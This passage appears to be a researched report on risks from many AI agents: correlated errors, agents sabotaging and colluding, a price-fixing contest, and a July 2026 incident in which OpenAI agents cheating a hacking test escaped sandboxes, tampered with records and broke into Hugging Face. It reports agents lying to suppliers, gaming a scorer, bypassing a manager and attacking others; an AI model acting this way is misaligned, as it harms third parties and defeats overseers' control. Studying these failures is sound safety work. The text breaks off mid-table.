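In August 2026 Anthropic described experiments in which its agents behaved alike. In an early one, 30 agents on one model came online at the same moment to build a game together. Eighteen started a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents each had to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

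Anthropic offers these as examples, and the agents in them had little history to distinguish them from one another. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, though still much less than people facing the same situation.

When copies of a model make the same mistakes, the average number of failures doesn't change, but the failures happen together, so months of good behaviour can end in hundreds of failures at once. Staff who could clean up after a few harmful actions a day might not cope with hundreds, although they would be more likely to notice them.

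### The effective number of opinions

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. The formula comes from averaging the agents' estimates. If each estimate has an error with variance v, the average of N estimates has variance v/N when the errors are independent and v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N when they are correlated. The effective number is how many independent agents would give an equally reliable average.

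For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about ten. The first hundred agents give an effective number of 9.2, and the other 900 together raise it by less than one. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many agents a company adds.

The formula assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation. In a real fleet, two agents that read the same file will probably make more similar errors than two that don't, so a single average ρ gives only an approximation.

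The formula is also a poor guide to majority votes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents is right 60% of the time. On one question in ten they all copy a single answer, and on the rest they judge independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.1, so the effective number is again about ten. A majority vote of ten independent agents would be right about 73% of the time, but this group's majority would be right about 96% of the time. When this group's majority is wrong, though, all 1,000 agents are almost always wrong.

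Even a modest correlation between advisers makes it far more likely that they will all be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions if they were independent, but they were all wrong about once in 2,000 when the hidden scores that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.2.

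### Whether other companies' models are different enough

Using models from several companies may not give an owner independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

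In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. A second calculation that didn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Rewording the prompt or keeping only one model per company barely changed the result.

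The correct answer in that test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The measure exaggerates shared bias. Two forecasters who sensibly answered "50%" to every question would have identical errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome.

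Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise the more general objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they reanalysed two sets of test results and allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will classify the affected questions as hard and fail to detect the correlation. For example, OpenAI's models looked unrelated to each other until the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison.

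When agents vote on an answer and fail together, the damage is the same whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because using a different model will help with a weakness specific to the first model but may not help with a question that is hard for every model.

### When the better model makes everyone worse off

Researchers worried about this kind of uniformity before language-model agents existed. Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease, and computer security experts had long warned of the same risk when many computers run the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that many decision-makers relying on one algorithm can do worse even if no disaster strikes.

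Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, even if the ranking is wrong. If both use their own judgement, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would hire better people if neither used it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms still do better by sharing it.

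*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the harm from monoculture in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture didn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

Using copies of one model does more damage when success depends on acting differently from others. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point, and the rest lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but when there were six Pro agents, they scored 0.33 less than the Flash-Lite agents because they tended to choose the same side. This was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the single agent's advantage could easily be due to chance.

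### How sensible retries jam a queue

Agents can also crowd out each other's work. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each step towards such a jam can make sense to the agent that takes it. Suppose 20 agents share a system that accepts one job a minute:

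1. All 20 submit a job. The system accepts one and rejects 19.
2. Asking again costs a rejected agent nothing, so it tries again a minute later, as do the others.
3. One agent works out that the next place goes to whoever asks first after it opens. It writes a program that asks every second, and usually wins.
4. The other agents have the same problem and the same model, so they write the same program. Everyone's chances are equal again, but the system now gets 60 times as many requests.
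5. Asking faster is once more an advantage, and the agents end up asking 30 times a second. Together they send about 2.2 million requests an hour for 60 places.

If rejecting a request uses any capacity, the system also has less left for the jobs. An agent that slows down while the others don't loses its turn. Agents on different models would have the same incentive not to slow down, so copying isn't the only cause. But copies tend to escalate together, whereas a group of people would probably include someone willing to wait or to suggest a rota.

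Waiting before a retry doesn't help if every client waits the same length of time. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes what can happen when a model provider fails and 100 clients switch to a backup that allows 15 requests a minute. The backup accepts a few and rejects the rest. The rejected clients all wait exactly two seconds, so they retry at the same moment and keep the backup at its limit.

More information can make the crowding worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B two. In all 12 groups where agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected, all 16 agents chose A, the ten it rejected switched to B, and the eight still waiting went back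 to A. Groups that couldn't see the figures finished sooner.

In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw proof that A was working again after a failure. When they ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A every time. Six jobs went through and B was left unused, although if a single agent had switched to B, it would have been guaranteed a place.

### Ways to spread agents out

The most reliable remedy for a jam is a rule that applies to every agent. *ContinuityBench* solved its problem by making each client wait longer after every rejection and adding a random amount to the wait. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of agents, sends all retries through one central gate. In a test with 11 agents, nine still failed when the only measure was a limit on how many could connect at once. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success depends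 on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Whoever controls the resource can also enforce a limit on each agent, so that sending requests faster gains nothing.

Giving agents different contexts can help even without a rule for using them. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the nine-agent test with a random number in each agent's context and no instructions for using it. When every agent had a different number, groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight possible jobs, up from 6.00 without numbers. When all nine had the same number, the average was only 5.12, so the benefit came from the difference between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, but Haiku and Luna still chose A almost every time. Haiku needed an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A, which raised its average to 7.46. In Chong and colleagues' game,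 random numbers made the stronger agents less alike in two of three group sizes but didn't restore their advantage.

Staggering agents' start times spreads out demand and lets later agents see what earlier ones have done. If the 30 game-building agents had started a few minutes apart, most could have seen that the branch already existed. Staggering doesn't correct a shared misjudgement, since a thousand agents that read an ambiguous memo at different times may all still misread it. But someone might notice the first few mistakes and prevent the rest.

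Mixing models reduces shared errors only modestly. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer hard multiple-choice questions and then debate them. Regardless of the number of copies, their final answers were no more varied than those of about 1.2 independent agents. Using teams drawn from three model families raised that limit to about 1.9. Debate can also reduce variety. On maths problems, 30 agents that reconsidered their answers alone remained as varied as about six independent agents, while 30 that debated were equivalent to fewer than two.

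Mixing models might even increase crowding. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that mixing models caused more overload when a shared resource was scarce and less when it was plentiful. The experiment used seven agents running on tiny, outdated models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The case for using different models is stronger when one agent checks another, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

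### The case for uniformity

Running one model everywhere also has advantages. A company can test one model thoroughly and learn something about every instance, whereas five models need five sets of tests. When someone finds a fault, the provider can correct it in all the instances at once. Staff also find copies easier to predict.

Using a variety of models can mean using worse ones. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as, or better than, the panel of nine. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms made the best hires when each used one of the newest models, although the mistakes of these models were more alike than those of a random selection. Among the markets that used language models, hires were worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model, but applicants who found work got jobs they liked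 better on average. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who all receive similar code may end up with similar security flaws, but also found that the narrower range can favour better solutions.

These advantages depend on finding the faults. A test that misses a fault in one copy will miss it in every copy, and a bad update reaches every instance as quickly as a good one. Tests of a single agent also won't reveal a backlog that appears only when hundreds of agents share a queue.

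The best choice of models therefore depends on the work. For a thousand agents reading separate invoices, the most accurate model is probably best, provided the company tries each update on a few agents first. A company that wants second opinions from its agents has more reason to use different models. Where agents compete for a resource, spare capacity may be the simplest solution. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, crowding did not reduce the number of completed jobs when the agents had one more round or only six jobs left to place.

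## Conflict and collusion between agents

The agents that crowded one server got in each other's way by accident. Agents also obstruct each other on purpose when their instructions conflict, and sometimes they cooperate when people wanted them to compete. Both have happened in experiments where nobody had told the agents to fight or collude.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave three instances of the same model the job of translating one Python program, each into a different language. None knew about the others. They worked from separate virtual machines on a program that ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched for four hours at a time. It had seen similar behaviour in real use of its agents.

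Each agent's progress looked to the others like damage to their own work. All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rival work, and planted hostile code that seemed to come from another agent. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

An episode could end with all three agents accepting a truce, one locking the others out by force, or all but one giving up. Some were never settled. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the episodes that ended well, agents left written apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to step in.

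The 98% covers only how the episodes ended. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Greater skill didn't prevent this because it also helps an agent take control of a machine faster. An agent that can work for hours is useful largely because it gets past obstacles without asking, and another agent's work can look like one more obstacle. Anthropic suspects that restraint depends on whether a model considers how others see the situation, and on whether it will stop and defer to a person when its instructions are unclear. Recognising the harm isn't enough, as an agent on Mythos Preview showed when it considered revoking the others' access. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but kept it as an option in case the fighting made the system unusable.

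A truce between agents may not give their users what they asked for either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved.

Two managers in a real company could easily give contradictory orders about shared code. But the agents in this experiment had enough access to lock each other out, and a careful administrator wouldn't normally give that much access to three agents on one machine. Someone at a company would also usually notice the clash within four hours, at least during the working day.

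### When sellers stop competing

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each paid the same wholesale price, 10, and had the goal of maximising its own profit. Buyers choose the cheapest seller, and sellers with the same price share the customers. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If everyone charges 14, any seller can charge 13.99 and take the whole market. The others then have the same reason to go lower, so in a single round the price should fall to about 10 and leave almost no profit.

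Repetition changes this, because a seller that undercuts today can expect a price war tomorrow. Let π be the total profit per round at the agreed high price, n the number of sellers, and δ the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. A patient seller has a δ close to 1. If all the sellers keep to the high price forever, each one's profits are worth:

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ))

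A seller that undercuts by a penny gets almost all of π once. If the others respond by charging cost from then on, it gets nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, δ must be at least 2/3. With eight, it must be at least 7/8, because each seller has a smaller share and so gains more by taking the whole market. Suppose the market is worth $24 a round and δ is 0.75. Three colluding sellers each get $8 a round, worth $32 in total, so none gains by undercutting the others to take $24 now. Eight colluding sellers each get $3 a round, worth only $12 in total, so any of them would do better to undercut.

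Impatience is unlikely to stop agents from colluding. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 99.99 cents today, so sellers that change prices daily could be patient enough to collude even if there were 7,000 of them. In real markets, other things hold prices down. Sellers may not notice a secret discount, their costs differ, and high profits attract new competitors. In theory, collusion is also impossible if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to avoid undercutting the others in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

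When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The board let them see quickly whether anyone had undercut, which is a condition for collusion.

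Identical prices don't prove collusion, because identical sellers would also arrive at one price under perfect competition. Collusion would show in how far that price stays above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report this or how many rounds the games lasted. The result with the private channel is clearer because the agents said what they were doing, so removing the channel may do more to hide collusion than to stop it.

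Collusion can last under this condition, but agents may not achieve it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, another game in which agents benefit from cooperating only if the others do too, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Sellers in real markets also differ in their models, costs and products. The market game is closest to an online marketplace where many sellers offer the same item and software sets the prices.

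### The vending-machine contest

Vending-Bench Arena is a longer test of competition between agents. Andon Labs, an AI security company, has each agent run a simulated vending machine at the same location as its rivals, which leads to price wars. Agents are scored on how much money they have at the end. In the version with a single machine, Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism.

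According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and recruited all three of its competitors. While running a machine, the model also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. It listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies for the year.

Anthropic attributed this kind of conduct to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which suggests that teaching agents not to be exploited can also teach them to exploit others. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen before, and the model also made less money than its predecessors.

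The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how, in June, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 then set a record score while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic had brought back some of the earlier training or the newer models learned the same habits another way.

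TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove how Opus 5 would act in a live business. The Arena rewards only money, whereas a real shopkeeper who refuses refunds risks complaints, bad reviews and lawsuits. But an owner who gave an agent a profit target and no other rules would come close to recreating the Arena's conditions.

### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

Even agents that work for the same person can become harder to control as a group. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people stop it or change what it does. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proved that two agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together.

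Their starting point is an agent that can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Waiting has a value because the person can block a harmful action, but it also has a cost because the person may block a good one. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

β measures how often the person makes mistakes. An agent waits if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person enough. When σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

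Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap it. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first:

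| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. The same is true of agent 2 when agent 1 scraps, so each is correctable alone. But they can't both settle on waiting:

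1. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches.
2. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too.
3. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would give −0.18, so it doesn't.

Both agents bypass the manager, and neither gains by changing course alone. Each agent expects that the other's campaign would lose money and that, if it waits, the manager may run only that campaign. Launching its own campaign at least reduces the loss.

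Correctability carries over if the campaigns' combined value is the sum of their separate values. The other campaign then adds the same amount whatever an agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choice. But a small departure from this is enough to break the result. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, the agent would expect to contribute 0.55 when the other agent launches, so it would launch too.

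The advertising example is very close to that limit, and its manager is fairly unreliable, rejecting a campaign worth 1 about 27% of the time. If the manager always chose the best outcome, waiting would never be worse for either agent. The agents also choose at the same time and can't talk to each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues showed why this matters with two countries' cyber-defence agents. Each agent expects 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Either outcome is stable, so a believable promise to wait could lead to the better one.

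The model resembles a company only where agents can act without approval. If the advertising software blocks a campaign until the manager approves it, the agents' preferences matter little.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Experiments have found a similar gap in ordinary teamwork, with no off-switch involved. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that American regulators had brought against companies. One asked for a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects to build a news recommender for which false stories attracted more views and a program to decide which intensive-care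 patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which for the consulting jobs meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more jobs outright, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

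Dividing up the work was part of the problem, because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethical concerns that agents with broad roles raised. Some agents ignored colleagues' objections and then stopped emailing the objectors. On the news project, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

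With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and almost vanished on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) followed this up on five Claude models, using teams of an orchestrator and eight coding agents for the software tasks. The sepsis program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. On the news task, the same model had the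 smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Even tests of a whole team may therefore not predict how it will behave on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they saw one. The gap shrank by about 84% after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

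Adding reviewers or a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the orchestrator write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought most teams close to the single agents' results, although Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points short on the news task.

These teams resemble real companies, where managers also set conflicting targets and divide work so that nobody sees all of it. But the researchers chose goals that no team could meet, and a real hospital would normally have clinicians check a triage program before using it. The single agent is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

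### Five office workflows

Companies have many rules that no single agent can check on its own. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (October 2026), in *EAIR*, tested five such rules in simulated office workflows, using ten models for each rule. Of their 1,158 runs, 1,020 were for the main experiments and the rest were supporting checks.

| Workflow | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating a customer | Payments together exceeded the company's limit | 47 of 60 runs (78%) |
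| Investigating an incident | A reviewer publicly blamed an outside supplier that wasn't at fault | 20% when a powerful vice-president blamed the supplier, 1.7% when an intern did |
| Requesting a discount | The customer received an email that misstated whether the discount had approval or was awaiting it | 38 of 150 runs (25%) |
| Passing on information | Restricted details reached someone without permission to see them | 70 of 90 runs (78%) |
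| Reviewing a contract | The job bypassed the reviewer with the necessary company policy | 149 of 240 runs (62%) |

In the compensation workflow, five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could approve a small payment, so the total could exceed the company's limit even if every payment was within the individual agent's limit. When the agents were under more pressure to perform, they paid out more and checked the customer's history less often. In the information workflow, a specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it didn't in any of the 90 runs.

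Four of the five failures occurred on all ten models, and no model was consistently the safest. This suggests that switching models wouldn't solve the problem. The rankings are rough, though, because some workflows had as few as six runs per model.

A failure inside a workflow didn't always cause harm at the end. In the discount workflow, later steps caught 60 of the 96 cases in which wrong information had appeared. In the contract workflow, the original mistake reached approval in only six of 240 runs.

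The percentages aren't estimates of how often these failures happen in real companies, although the roles, approval limits and handoffs resemble those in real offices. Ma and colleagues built each workflow to bring out one particular failure, and the customer seeking compensation was a model playing an opportunist. Human staff also exceed shared budgets and defer to vice-presidents, but the researchers didn't have people do the same jobs, so the results don't establish whether agents are worse.

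The repairs were mostly ordinary controls. Attaching the requester's permissions to each request stopped unauthorised disclosures in all 20 retests. Across the five repaired workflows, the original failure returned in three of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. Those retests used only one model, and new audits of the repaired workflows found 30 other possible problems.

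## How 1,200 OpenAI agents came to cooperate in July 2026

Researchers had designed the groups of agents in those office workflows. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group even though OpenAI had meant each one to work alone on a test of hacking skill, in a sandbox (a closed computing environment). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

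Two reports from 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI's report covers events from the spring to the public disclosure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on how the agents reasoned and cooperated during the main week. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

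### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents could install software packages in their sandboxes from a shared internal server. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the server, so they could post there without breaking in. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity.

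On 26 June agents working on the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The activity continued until it knocked out the server late on 4 July.

On 5 July responders discovered the unauthorised changes, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a fresh server the next day, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that a message board had existed or why it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had identified one.

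Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. By the following afternoon some were leaving messages on the new server, and that night an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board that most of the others joined. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July it found a flaw in how Hugging Face handled uploaded datasets, which let agents read files on the company's servers. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, got one of the servers to run its commands. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

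The attack had already weakened by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had gone. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a different intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, some with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two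 of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### How separate agents became a group

Each ExploitGym task names a software flaw that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, which proves that it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the named flaw can't be used this way, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

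PHASEONE10841 had one of the impossible tasks. It worked out that the target program threw away whatever the named flaw produced, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It had noticed signs of other agents on the shared server, and it asked them for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many messages were so terse that an outsider would have struggled to follow them, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, and already had much of the context. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. Some had started another board about five hours before the main one, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes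 independently, about five hours apart.

Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and passed, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine how each agent got its flag and fail any that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. Along the way, agents also broke out of their sandboxes and tampered with records of their own actions.

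#### An orchestrator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task arrived. It appears in METR's report as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 wrote up its findings and handed over the work. PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

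This made PHASEONE[big] an orchestrator, though a weaker one than in an ordinary team, because it hadn't launched the other agents and could only persuade them. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through another agent. Stopping it would have slowed the group but probably wouldn't have ended it. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents, including JAN183411, did most of the coordinating.

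#### Rules for avoiding clashes

Hundreds of agents were now using the same files and tools, and they developed conventions to avoid getting in each other's way. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file or post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone. It could also announce a plan and wait to see whether anyone replied VETO.

In one case a file that a team depended on disappeared, and its owner didn't answer messages. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

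The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it before going ahead. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Agents could also post under each other's names, and on 13 July one did so by accident. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could check their signatures. Even so, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

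Such rules were probably easier to follow here than they would have been in Anthropic's translation experiment, because most agents on the board had the same goal.

#### Recruiters

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent could gather evidence about the scorer by submitting its work, but submitting ended its run, so only other agents could use what it found. PHASEONE[big] assigned some long-running agents to look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer for such experiments.

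Agents often argued that the volunteer had little to lose. They called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen a flag that came from cheating, because they believed the scorer would then fail them whatever they did. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did. In another case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its machine, promised to report back and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

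The argument was wrong, because without the check a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag. The agents had spread a false belief among themselves, which made them easier to persuade to give up their runs.

METR thinks the group achieved several things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But during the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

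### Why so many joined the attack

The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of what they posted was related to the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

That percentage doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board. The ones that found it usually had an impossible task and had started looking for a way to cheat.

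METR had an AI system examine the chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Many agents gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
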